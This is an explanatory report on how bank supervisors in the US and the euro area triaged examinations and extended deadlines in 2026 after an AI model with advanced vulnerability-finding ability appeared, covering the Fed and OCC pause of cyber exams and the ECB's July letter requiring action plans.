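# Supervisory triage and deadline relief when AI capabilities jump

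## Scheduled checks, their purpose and the kinds of relief

An oversight body is any public or independent organisation that checks firms, products or AI systems. When it has more checks than its staff can carry out, it can use supervisory triage, which means ranking cases by urgency and expected benefit, handling those at the top of the list and postponing the rest. Deadline relief gives firms more time to report, reply or repair a weakness. Neither practice is new. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* records that the US central bank paused examinations or replaced them with monitoring during the 2020 pandemic so that banks could attend to their customers. In 2026 the reason was an AI model far better at attacking software than earlier ones. This was a capability shock, a sudden rise in what AI systems can do that is large enough to make existing oversight plans out of date.

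The purpose of a check determines what an oversight body loses by postponing it. Banks are a convenient first example because their supervisors follow a calendar and publish a good deal about it.

### How a bank supervisor divides its year

A supervisor is an oversight body that monitors individual firms continuously. The three federal bank supervisors in the United States are the Federal Reserve (the Fed); the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Much of their work consists of scheduled checks, meaning examinations, inspections, questionnaires and tests that fall due at set times, whether or not there are signs of trouble.

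How often scheduled examinations fall due depends mainly on a bank's size. According to the Federal Reserve's *Approaches to Bank Supervision*, a community bank with less than $10 billion in assets is examined every 12 to 18 months. If its condition is satisfactory, examiners seldom contact it between examinations, though they read the figures it files each quarter. A poor rating can shorten the cycle to six months. The eight American banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system each go through about 27 examinations of their own a year and about 20 "horizontal" ones, in which examiners study a single topic at several banks at once. These figures date from 2023 or before and are best read as orders of magnitude.

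Part of this calendar is set by law. The OCC's *Examinations*, an archived guide, cites the statute that sets the minimum frequency and scope of examinations. When Congress raised the size limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, the three agencies wrote the change into their rules, as the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) announced in September. Other checks are required only by agency policy. Examiners of community banks had to assess fair-lending risk in every cycle and test flood-insurance coverage once every three cycles, until the OCC (2025) decided to drop both requirements. An agency in a hurry can postpone a check it created itself far more easily than one Congress imposed.

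The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and plans this work in yearly rounds. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* explains that every bank receives its own examination programme at the start of each round. Some checks, such as questionnaires, cover most banks together to gather facts and compare practices. Others examine one bank, either through a "deep dive" into a topic that worries its supervisory team or through an on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the bank's premises with a fixed scope and time frame.

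An American examination follows a similar sequence. Examiners choose what to look at, then tell the bank in writing which documents they want and whom they will interview. They test processes, meet managers and deliver a written report, which includes a supervisory finding if they find a weakness that the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve grades these findings as a "matter requiring attention" or, for more serious or persistent problems, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Management must fix the weakness, and examiners must then assess the fix, usually by examining again.

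Every finding therefore comes with a remediation deadline, the date by which the firm must have corrected the weakness. For an ordinary matter, the bank has "a reasonable period of time", according to Community Banking Connections' *Understanding and Responding to Supervisory Messages*, and examiners can raise the matter to the higher grade if the bank takes too long. For the higher grade, the bank must act within a short period or even immediately, and under Federal Reserve guidance the matter stays open until examiners have confirmed the correction. The ECB sometimes sets deadlines in stages. After a 2022 review of how banks manage climate risk, it gave them interim dates in 2023 and a final one at the end of 2024.

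American supervisors now issue formal findings on narrower grounds. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a joint rule with the FDIC, examiners may issue one only for a violation of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. Lesser weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which the bank need not act on. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Fed did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Examiners can no longer issue a formal finding for a missing security procedure,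 for example, unless they can connect it to financial harm or a breach of law. Fewer findings mean fewer remediation deadlines for supervisors to extend when a shock comes.

### What a scheduled check does

The most obvious purpose of scheduled checks is to find problems that nobody has reported. A bank's quarterly figures show its losses, but rarely the practices that will cause later ones. When the ECB reviewed lending to small and medium-sized firms, it found that some banks used outdated data in their assessments and that early-warning systems often relied on ratings alone. Such defects can stay out of the accounts until the loans go bad, so a supervisor that acted only on alarms would learn of them late.

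Scheduled examinations also affect a bank before the examiner arrives, because managers who expect a visit have a reason to put things in order. A pause with no stated end could weaken this deterrent effect, even at firms that had no examination due during the pause. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of inspections among Texas savings institutions and in two randomised trials.

Scheduled checks also create a record that lets supervisors compare results over time. The ECB reported in 2025 that operational and IT risk had the worst average scores of all, and that banks' average score for risk data and reporting had not improved on the previous year. It could make that year-on-year comparison because it had scored the banks the year before. Skipping a round leaves a gap in the record. A substitute check, which is a narrower or faster check that replaces the postponed one, may produce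 results that can't be compared with those from other years.

Regular contact also keeps examiners familiar with the firm. Each of the largest US banks has a team of 15 to 20 examiners who work on no other bank. The Federal Reserve says its frequent meetings with managers help it keep up with changes in the bank's activities, management and policies, and decide whether to change planned examinations. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) estimated how long confidential information from a bank's last examination remains useful for judging its present condition. On average, the information stopped being useful after six to twelve quarters, and it lost value faster in bad years for the industry. For banks with low ratings, it was useful for only about three to six quarters, according to the San Francisco Fed's *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, which judged yearly examinations "quite reasonable"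 on this evidence.

By that estimate, a one-quarter delay does little harm at a sound bank but may use up most of the remaining margin at a weak one. The 18-month cycle, or six quarters, is at the short end of the range for the average bank and at the long end for weak banks, which is a good reason for the law to limit it to well-managed and well-capitalised banks. But the estimate covers banks' general condition in the 1990s. An examiner's knowledge of a bank's software defences may go out of date much faster once attackers have new tools.

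### Pauses, extensions and phase-ins

An oversight body can reduce the burden on firms in three ways. It can pause its own checks, either stopping or postponing them, as the Fed and the OCC did with cyber examinations of banks in May 2026. It can extend a deadline, giving a firm more time to report, reply or correct a finding. For example, a bank might get until December instead of June to repair its access controls. It can also phase in a new requirement on a timetable set in advance, as the European Union is doing with its "output floor". The floor limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models, and the ECB expects its effect to grow as the phase-in proceeds.

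A phase-in doesn't change any date already set, because firms learn the whole timetable before the duty begins. Pauses and extensions do change existing dates, which raises the question of when the old dates return. A sunset settles this by fixing, when the relief is granted, the date on which it ends unless the oversight body renews it. The longer cycle for banks between $3 billion and $6 billion is instead a lower level of checking, with no end date and no postponed examinations for the supervisor to make up later. Much of the argument about any given relief is over whether it will quietly become a reduction of this kind.

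The three also differ in whose time they save. An examination uses two scarce resources, and the more visible is the supervisor's staff. The OCC, which oversees roughly a thousand institutions, had 3,482 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 2,767 in fiscal 2026, a fall of about a fifth, according to US Treasury budget figures. The Fed planned to cut its supervision and regulation division in Washington from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, Banking Dive reported. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and former head of supervision there, argued that these cuts would impair supervisors' ability to respond quickly to risks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

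Staff time at the firm is also scarce. Employees have to assemble documents, attend interviews and write the plan of correction, and in an examination of cyber defences this work often falls to the engineers who would otherwise be installing security updates. The ECB considers the workload of both supervisors and banks when it plans, and says that its recent reforms have reduced overlapping requests to banks.

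A pause in scheduled examinations immediately frees the supervisor's examiners and spares the bank some interviews. Deadlines for fixing earlier findings still apply, so a pause does not help an engineer who is busy repairing last year's weakness. Extending those deadlines helps the engineer but does little for the examiners, who continue their scheduled work and only check the repair later. A phase-in spreads the bank's work to comply with a new rule over several years and gives the supervisor time to learn the rule. It can only help with duties that have not yet begun, and it is of little use against something that arrives within weeks.

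Relief also helps against a shock only to the extent that it frees people who can respond to that shock. Postponing a review of mortgage lending frees mortgage specialists and the bankers they would have questioned, but neither group can do much about a flaw in an operating system.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Postponed checks do not vanish. The backlog is the stock of checks that are due and not yet done, and over any period it follows a simple rule:

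backlog at the end = backlog at the start + checks due − checks done

If 100 checks fall due each year, evenly spread, and the oversight body starts with no backlog, a three-month pause creates a backlog of 25. With 10% spare capacity, the body can do 110 checks a year, 100 new and 10 from the backlog, so it needs two and a half years to catch up. In general, the recovery time in years is the length of the pause in years divided by the spare capacity as a share of the yearly load (0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 2.5). With 5% spare capacity, recovery takes five years, and with none, the backlog never clears.

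Staff cuts enter the same sum. If an oversight body with no slack loses a fifth of its capacity while 100 checks still fall due, it does 80, and the backlog grows by 20 a year without any pause. (This is no forecast for the OCC, which has reduced the number of checks due as well as its staff.)

Apart from hiring, the body can deal with the backlog in three ways. It can cancel some of the postponed checks, which is a blunt form of triage. If the law permits a longer gap, it can move the whole calendar back by a quarter, so that every firm waits 15 months once instead of 12 and no firm counts as overdue. Or it can lengthen the cycle permanently. Going from 12 to 18 months cuts 100 checks a year to about 67, and a body able to do 110 a year would then clear its backlog of 25 in about seven months. This works quickly, but it turns a temporary pause into a permanent reduction in checks.

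### The capability shock of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at computer security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for being hard to attack, and let an outsider crash any machine running it just by connecting. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic's testers were most troubled by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link these into a complete chain. Anthropic therefore withheld it from general release. Under Project Glasswing it gave access to eleven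 launch partners, including one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Within weeks, some security specialists were calling the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos Preview overblown, as Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at building attacks from known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations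 were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models were already good at it. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI nonetheless concluded that wide access to such abilities would force defenders to patch much faster.

A supervisor that planned its 2026 examinations using the earlier trend would have expected this level of skill around November, seven months later than it arrived and in time for the next year's plan. Specialist forecasters also underestimated the pace. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that AI cyber capabilities doubled every eight months. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend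 too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

The ECB had planned two inspection campaigns for its 2026–28 programme, one on cybersecurity and one on outside suppliers. When it discussed cyber threats, the AI danger it described was that banks might deploy AI applications without enough thought for security. By May 2026, the more pressing danger was an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview, and officials in several countries were already meeting banks to discuss it.

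## The Fed and OCC pause of bank cyber exams in May 2026

The first official American response to Mythos Preview was a warning in April 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, called in the heads of the largest US banks to discuss the model. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo attended, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described the meeting in a speech on 27 April, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026), and called such discussions "extremely beneficial" for protecting the banking system.

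Several large banks then used the model to test their own software. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Bloomberg, 20 May) that banks including JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had formed secretive teams for this work. Some executives had panicked at how quickly the model found weaknesses in code. After several weeks of testing, some of that panic had eased, and the banks had a long list of repairs to make. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorganChase, said in mid-May that he thought the bank had hundreds of people working on this full time.

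Bloomberg reported that the Fed and the OCC were pausing some cyber-related examinations of the largest banks. The agencies wanted to give the banks time to strengthen their systems while both banks and regulators tested the new technology. One of Bloomberg's sources also said the OCC was running its own trial of Mythos.

### What is on the record

All public information about the pause comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The OCC declined to comment, and the Fed had no immediate comment. Later coverage adds little. The Next Web wrote that the regulators wanted to understand Mythos first-hand before they resumed examining the banks' preparedness, but this is probably an inference, because Bloomberg reported no such condition and The Next Web cites no source of its own. The same article quotes Bowman as if she were reassuring the public about the pause, but she spoke more than three weeks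 before the news broke and did not mention a pause.

Officials came closest to addressing the reported pause on 4 June, when the heads of the bank regulators testified to the House Financial Services Committee. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked who had received access to Mythos. Bowman said she could not disclose that, then volunteered, "We have not ceased our cyber exams." According to Rev's transcript, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Hearing*, she also said the Fed was still working with banks to understand how they planned to respond. Her statement rules out a complete stop at the Fed but is compatible with postponing some exams at some banks, which is all that Bloomberg had reported. She neither confirmed nor denied that report.

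Neither agency appears to have published the terms of the pause. Outsiders do not know which exams the agencies postponed, at how many banks or for how long, whether examiners carried out substitute checks, or whether the pause had an end date. As of December 2026, neither agency seems to have announced that the postponed exams have resumed, so it is unclear whether the pause is over.

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, because examinations are confidential and a list of defences that nobody is checking would help an attacker. An end date would help an attacker much less, and it would let Congress and the public see whether the exams had resumed on time.

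The OCC had recently ordered a more definite pause, which specified its scope, its length and the treatment of older findings. On 8 October 2025 its chief national bank examiner, Jay Gallagher, told staff by email to defer all fair-lending exams through 31 January and to stop pending reviews as soon as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes ‘Debanking’* (2025). The email also told examiners to consult their managers about fair-lending findings that banks had not yet resolved. The public learned of the pause only because Bloomberg Law obtained the email, so an equally definite instruction on cyber exams may exist but not have leaked. The end date also didn't guarantee a return to the old level of checking, since the OCC decided in the same year to stop requiring a fair-lending assessment in every supervisory cycle for community banks.

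### Testing the case for the pause

The people who described the pause to Bloomberg defended it mainly by saying that the banks needed the time. This is plausible, since cyber exams and security updates often compete for the same engineers, and Dimon's "hundreds of people" suggests there was a lot of repair work. But neither the banks nor the agencies have published how many staff hours a cyber exam takes, so outsiders can't estimate how much extra patching the pause allowed.

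The benefit also depends on which banks received the relief. A bank with access to Mythos had a new list of its own flaws to repair, while a bank without access was mostly waiting for updates from its software suppliers and had less reason to skip an exam. The regulators would not tell Foster which banks had the model, so outsiders cannot check whether the paused exams were at banks with access. Bloomberg did not report whether the agencies extended any remediation deadlines.

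Another argument for postponing exams, which Bloomberg's sources did not make, is that a cyber exam produces documents describing a bank's unrepaired weaknesses, and each copy the supervisor keeps could be stolen. In July the bank regulators restricted how their staff send and store highly sensitive exam data. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that examiners could use on-site reviews instead, and that banks would get notice of a data compromise within 72 hours. On-site reviews weaken this argument by reducing the risk of a leak, but they still take up the engineers' time.

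The regulators needed time as well. An exam designed in 2025 might check whether a bank installs urgent updates within a period that was safe against slower attackers, and a bank could pass it and still be exposed. It makes sense to learn what the new tool can do before deciding what to test. The OCC also needed better technology. Jonathan Gould, who heads it as Comptroller of the Currency, told the House committee that his examiners "lacked modern technology to do their jobs" and that the agency would start that summer to replace computer platforms from the early 2000s. Yet a trial of one model occupies a small team. It would justify postponing exams for a few months if the same specialists are needed for both jobs, or if the agency wants the results before it rewrites its tests. The OCC does not appear to have published what it learned.

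Bloomberg's sources also said that examiners were still engaged with the banks on cyber issues. Bowman's testimony supports this, as does the presence of dedicated examiner teams at the largest banks. But such contact is worse than an exam at finding problems that the bank has missed. In a meeting, examiners hear what managers believe about their defences, so they won't hear about a missing update on a server that the managers have forgotten. In an exam, they can test a sample of systems and put the results in a written report.

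The last argument for the pause was that delaying exams does not mean less oversight. That can be true in the long run if examiners eventually carry out every postponed exam, but clearing even a three-month backlog can take years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a window of six to twelve months to repair tens of thousands of flaws before rival laboratories had similar models, The Next Web reported. Such a short window favours a pause, because it made engineers' time in May unusually valuable. But it also meant that an exam postponed by a year could come after attackers had the tools. On Amodei's estimate, a one-quarter pause looks sensible and an open-ended one looks dangerous. The agencies have not disclosed which they chose.

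### Cuts that were already under way

The agencies' ability to catch up depends on their capacity, which they had begun to reduce before Mythos was known outside Anthropic. When Bowman announced the Fed's cut of about 30% in October 2025, she said the aim was to run the supervision division "with a flatter organizational structure and fewer management layers", Banking Dive reported. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected within days, warning that taking "more cops off of the Wall Street beat" would help bring on another financial crisis, according to the committee's *Warren Presses Fed for Details on Reported 30% Cuts* (2025).

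Bowman told the House committee that the Fed had "not reduced our examination staff at all", because its examiners work for the 12 regional Reserve Banks, which have about 4,000 examination staff. The cut falls on the division in Washington, which writes rules and guidance and directs the examiners' work. If she is right, the Fed has as many examiners as before, but fewer people to decide what an exam should contain when a new danger makes the old one obsolete. Asked whether 4,000 was adequate, she replied that "it may be too few". If so, the Fed would have little spare capacity to clear a backlog.

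The OCC is more constrained, since Treasury budget figures show its total staff falling by about a fifth in a single year. Gould told the committee that the agency had also removed fixed examination requirements and limited how many workdays an exam may take. He argued that the OCC had not always allocated examiners in proportion to risk, and that the rules written after the 2008 financial crisis had burdened small banks the most. He gave the same reasons when Timothy Moore, a North Carolina Republican, asked about his own bill to extend the 18-month exam cycle to more community banks.

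Longer cycles at small banks could free examiners for more urgent work, but few of those examiners are likely to specialise in cyber defence at a bank the size of Citigroup, and small banks are exposed to the same attackers. Foster told the regulators that small banks had not received the same level of cyber defence as large ones. Gould said he too was concerned about a "cyber moat", real or perceived, around the largest banks, and wanted to concentrate on the companies that supply technology to smaller banks, according to American Banker's *Bank prudential regulators House testimony*. A $5 billion bank whose last exam ended in April 2026, before its examiners had heard much about Mythos, might now wait until October 2027 for the next one.

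The agencies have also changed what examiners may do with the weaknesses they find. In autumn 2025 all three federal supervisors announced that their examiners would focus mainly on capital, liquidity, credit quality and other direct threats to a bank's stability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bank Exam Changes Spell Biggest Overhaul Since 2008 Crisis* (2025). On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted the joint rule that limits formal findings. In announcing it, they gave material financial risks priority over concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC and FDIC, 2026). Bowman had offered some support for this at the June hearing, where she said that the Fed had reviewed all its outstanding matters requiring attention and that many of them concerned paperwork, procedure or departures from "best practices" designed for very different banks.

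These reviews also affect deadlines. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, said that his agency would close outstanding criticisms that did not meet the new standard and convert the rest into matters requiring attention, American Banker reported. Closing a finding removes its remediation deadline, which gives the bank more relief than any extension would. The FDIC has not said how many of the criticisms it expects to close are about computer security.

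### Warren's objection

Warren tied these changes to AI in a letter to Bessent on 3 June, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She didn't mention the exam pause. She mainly criticized the proposed version of the August rule, under which a cyber weakness would count as an "unsafe or unsound practice" only if it was likely, not merely possible or plausible, to materially harm the bank's finances. Warren argued that examiners may be unable to estimate that likelihood for a flaw that has been discovered but not yet exploited. She added that the government had "slashed" the bank examiner workforce and had cut almost a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses.

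The agencies adopted the rule anyway. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October Warren called on the agencies to scrap the policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because these could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

Her point about probability is good, but it doesn't apply equally to the rule's two tests. The word "likely" appears in the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, which, as Orrick explains, the agencies wrote for the purposes of section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the section containing their formal enforcement powers. An ordinary finding requires only that the practice could reasonably be expected to cause material harm. Mythos arguably makes that easier to show. An examiner who finds an important system missing security updates can now point out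 that an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit the weakness cheaply.

Weak routines, such as keeping an incomplete list of software or taking too long to approve updates, are a harder case because they may not involve a specific vulnerability that an examiner could link to a specific loss. Before an attack, they are often the only signs of trouble, yet they closely resemble the process concerns that the agencies now want examiners to put second. Warren's objection seems right on this point. Her claim about the workforce is less well supported. It conflicts with Bowman's testimony about the Fed, and although it fits the OCC's budget figures, those count all staff, not only examiners.

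### What supervisors were asking by June and October

Examiners asked banks more about AI after May, which suggests that their attention had not merely fallen. By June, OCC and Fed examiners were using routine exams to have banks map out where they used AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report that relied on three unnamed sources. They asked what data an AI tool could reach or infer, whether the bank had a "kill switch" for it, who had the authority to use that switch, and how the bank would manage if a supplier's system were breached. One source said that AI now came up in every bank examination.

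Most of those questions concern the AI that banks use themselves. A supervisor could press hard on problems such as a lending model reading customer files it should not see, while postponing tests of how well the bank can keep out a criminal who uses a model like Mythos. The questions about suppliers bear on both risks. This pattern of questioning fits the stated purpose of the pause, because a bank's compliance and risk staff can answer many of the questions without taking engineers away from repairs.

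Examiners had little written guidance for asking these questions. In April the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC had amended their guidance on managing the risks of banks' statistical models to clarify that it does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or code, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. In her speech Bowman said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that she expected banks' other risk-management practices to cover the new systems. The three agencies planned to issue a formal request for information before deciding whether to write more specific guidance. Reuters's sources said the technology was moving so fast that any formal guidance might soon be out of date.

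State supervisors went further in their written guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many of the smaller institutions that had no part in the Mythos trials may face these questions. Federal supervisors emphasized the banks' own responsibility. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported that on 29 September Bowman urged boards and managers to actively prevent cyber incidents and said that oversight should fit a bank's size and complexity.

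By October, federal regulators were asking banks about risks closer to the one that prompted the pause. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, whether they deployed Chinese-developed models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The sources were again unnamed. This evidence suggests that supervisors shifted their attention towards AI rather than simply reducing it. But the reports describe examiners asking banks about their controls, not testing whether a bank's defences would hold against a model like Mythos, which is closer to what a cyber exam is for.

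The ECB did set a public deadline, 31 October, for some of the same banks. Its July demands on AI-related cyber weaknesses covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

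## The ECB's July 2026 letter: a later questionnaire and a new action plan

On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of every bank that the ECB supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave the banks five more months to complete an annual questionnaire about their computer systems and told them to draw up a plan for defending those systems. The ECB published the letter the same day, so the postponed check and its new deadline are public. The Fed and the OCC have disclosed less about their pause of cyber exams.

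### What the banks had asked for

The ECB had been discussing relief with the industry since May. On 12 May its officials met online with the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, and offered to consider short-term relief so that banks could concentrate on urgent repairs. AFME replied on 26 May with a letter, *Frontier AI* (2026), which asked the ECB to cancel the IT Risk Questionnaire and to delay on-site inspections and threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack a bank's live systems as real intruders would. AFME argued that these checks take up time that specialists need for repairing flaws.

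AFME also wanted examiners to tolerate more downtime, because installing updates faster means interrupting services more often. It asked the ECB to tell banks about this leniency directly, since a public announcement "could inadvertently undermine confidence in the financial system". The ECB's *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024), which compares the banks the ECB supervises, gives some support to the point about downtime. It found that changes to IT systems were by far the most important cause of outages.

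The banks got part of what AFME wanted. The ECB postponed the questionnaire instead of cancelling it and agreed to consider delaying inspections for individual banks. Buch did not mention penetration tests, but she wrote that the requirements of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law that prescribes those tests, remain "highly relevant and valid". On downtime, she only suggested that banks might need to revisit their own limits on IT risk. AFME had not asked for the action plan.

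### What the ECB demanded and what it postponed

| Work | Decision | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan against AI-enabled attacks | New demand | Due 31 October 2026 |
| Open findings on IT security and the plan's focus areas | Priority | "Without delay" |
| IT Risk Questionnaire | Deadline extension | From September 2026 to February 2027 |
| On-site inspections and deep dives | Possible changes, bank by bank | No general date |
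| Other repairs that need a lot of IT risk staff | Possible changes, bank by bank | No general date |

Each action plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timeline. In the short term, banks were to install security updates faster and in greater numbers, improve their monitoring, use AI in their defences, and check that they could manage the risks from outside suppliers. They were to prioritise internet-facing systems, including any software from suppliers or open-source projects. The structural part of the plan covered slower work, such as replacing systems that their makers no longer support, adding defences behind the outer one, and preparing to recover from an attack. In an annex, Buch added that boards should assess whether IT budgets and staffing were sufficient for the faster pace.

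The plan went to the bank's joint supervisory team, the ECB and national supervisors responsible for that bank. The team was to discuss the plan with management and then monitor progress. A bank that misses a date in its own plan can therefore expect questions from supervisors who already know it well. In effect, the ECB set new deadlines when it postponed the questionnaire.

It is unclear whether banks ended up with less paperwork. The plan took up IT risk staff's time in the same autumn weeks that the questionnaire would have. But a bank facing this threat ought to write such a plan anyway, and reporting last year's staff vacancies in a questionnaire doesn't help it repair its systems. The questionnaire is now due in February, when the same staff should be busy carrying out the plan.

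### Which repairs can wait

The letter set priorities among older supervisory findings. Banks had to deal promptly with open findings on IT security and on the plan's focus areas, including those from past inspections and the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. Buch warned that old weaknesses could become more serious as attackers got faster. Supervisory teams could let other repairs wait, especially those unrelated to the focus areas that needed a lot of work from the bank's IT risk staff.

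A bank might have open findings on slow security updates, poor data in its risk reports, and how it values the property behind its mortgages. It must fix the updates now. The data problem might wait, because fixing it takes IT risk staff who could be helping with the updates. The case for delaying the mortgage work is much weaker, since that would mainly free property valuers. Extending all three deadlines would have given the bank more relief without making it any more secure.

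The boundary is hard to draw. The annex's focus areas include lists of IT equipment, access controls, backups, outdated systems, staff training, suppliers and budgets, which cover most of what an IT inspector might criticise, and Buch gave supervisory teams no more precise test. If the teams read the list broadly, very few IT findings can wait and the offer gives banks little relief. Similar banks may also get different answers if each team reads the list in its own way.

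Work on data quality is a likely candidate for delay because it is absent from the focus areas and depends heavily on IT staff. Data quality is also a long-standing weakness. In the 2024 comparison, banks rated their controls over it as the least mature of all, and the ECB saw only limited progress during 2023. About a fifth of the banks had no data architecture model, a map of where a bank keeps its data and how they move between systems. Losses from data-related incidents had risen from €16.4 million to €38.6 million in a year, mainly at a few banks. A short delay would do little harm at a bank that is already well into its repairs, but it would give a bank that has put them off for years another excuse to wait.

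### What the questionnaire supplies

The ECB's two major sources of information on IT risk are banks' own reports and supervisors' findings from on-site inspections, according to the ECB's *Evolving IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024). The July letter allows delays to both. The questionnaire is one of the banks' reports and is meant to collect the same information from every bank in the same form.

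In the 2026 edition, the ECB's 33-page *IT Risk Questionnaire (ITRQ) Publication* (2026), banks report how many IT staff and vacancies they have, what they spend on security, how many attacks succeeded, and how many hours on average they took to detect each attack and recover. They also count overdue audit findings and outdated systems that connect to outside networks. Finally, they score themselves, and the ECB has described the scores as covering five areas of risk and ten areas of control.

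The form is designed to make answers comparable over time. For each question, a bank must say whether its definition of the item has changed since last year, and it must explain any change in its risk scores. In the 2024 comparison, for example, the ECB found that several banks had not taken basic steps to identify their IT risks, and that few of them had fixed this over the previous three years.

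The effect of the five-month delay depends on when the questionnaire was originally due, and the sources give different dates. Buch wrote of an annual collection due in September 2026, but banks had submitted their last questionnaire only that February. The deadline was 27 February in 2026 and 28 February in 2025, according to a list of data requests kept by the Dutch central bank, DNB (2026). Banks also answered in the first quarter in 2019, according to the ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the SREP IT Risk Questionnaire*. DNB's updated list of 9 July, two days after the letter, still gave only the February date, while AFME had written of a questionnaire in June.

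The ECB does not seem to have explained the timing publicly, but the most likely explanation is that it had planned to bring the next round forward to the autumn, perhaps sending out the forms in June, and that the extension moved it back to its usual time of year. If so, the extension lengthened the gap between two rounds from about seven months to the usual twelve, and no year will be missing from the series.

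The ECB loses an early look at the banks after the shock, though this is a much smaller loss than missing a year of answers. Its latest comparable answers cover 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it will have no newer ones until ten months after that announcement. Answers in September could have shown which banks had too few security staff, or a growing backlog of overdue repairs, while there was still time to change their action plans.

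### How far the action plans fill the gap

The ECB planned to compare all the action plans in what it calls a horizontal analysis, looking for trends, common difficulties and areas for improvement, and then share its conclusions with the banks. This comparison can replace some of the questionnaire's checks. For example, supervisors can notice that a bank has forgotten its open-source software or has allowed two years for a job that others expect to finish in six months.

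The plans are much less useful for producing figures. Buch gave the banks a list of areas to cover, with possible actions under each, but no common form and no numbers to report. One bank might list 40 outdated systems with a replacement date for each, while another promises to speed up its modernisation programme. On the questionnaire, both would report how many critical outdated systems they had at the end of the year. The questionnaire also records what a bank has, whereas a plan describes what it intends to do, so supervisors need both to notice when a bank with a quarter of its security posts vacant has submitted an ambitious plan.

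On the other hand, the plans deal with the right threat. The ECB wrote the 2026 questionnaire before the shock, and in one question it asks how many security fixes are more than a year late or will take more than a year. A one-year threshold is very generous when an attacker may need only hours. If the ECB had sent out the same form in September, the answers would have been comparable with those from earlier years, but the questions would have been partly out of date. It can use the extra months to revise the form and ask more about speed, though every question it changes makes comparison harder.

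Banks write both documents about themselves, and self-assessments can miss problems. In the 2024 comparison, banks acknowledged that the handling of security updates was among their weakest security controls. But almost all of them reported that they had generally implemented the main controls on changes to their IT systems, while inspectors found that banks had not adequately documented, tested and approved changes before putting them into use. Installing a security update is one such change, so the inspectors had found faults in the process that banks now have to speed up.

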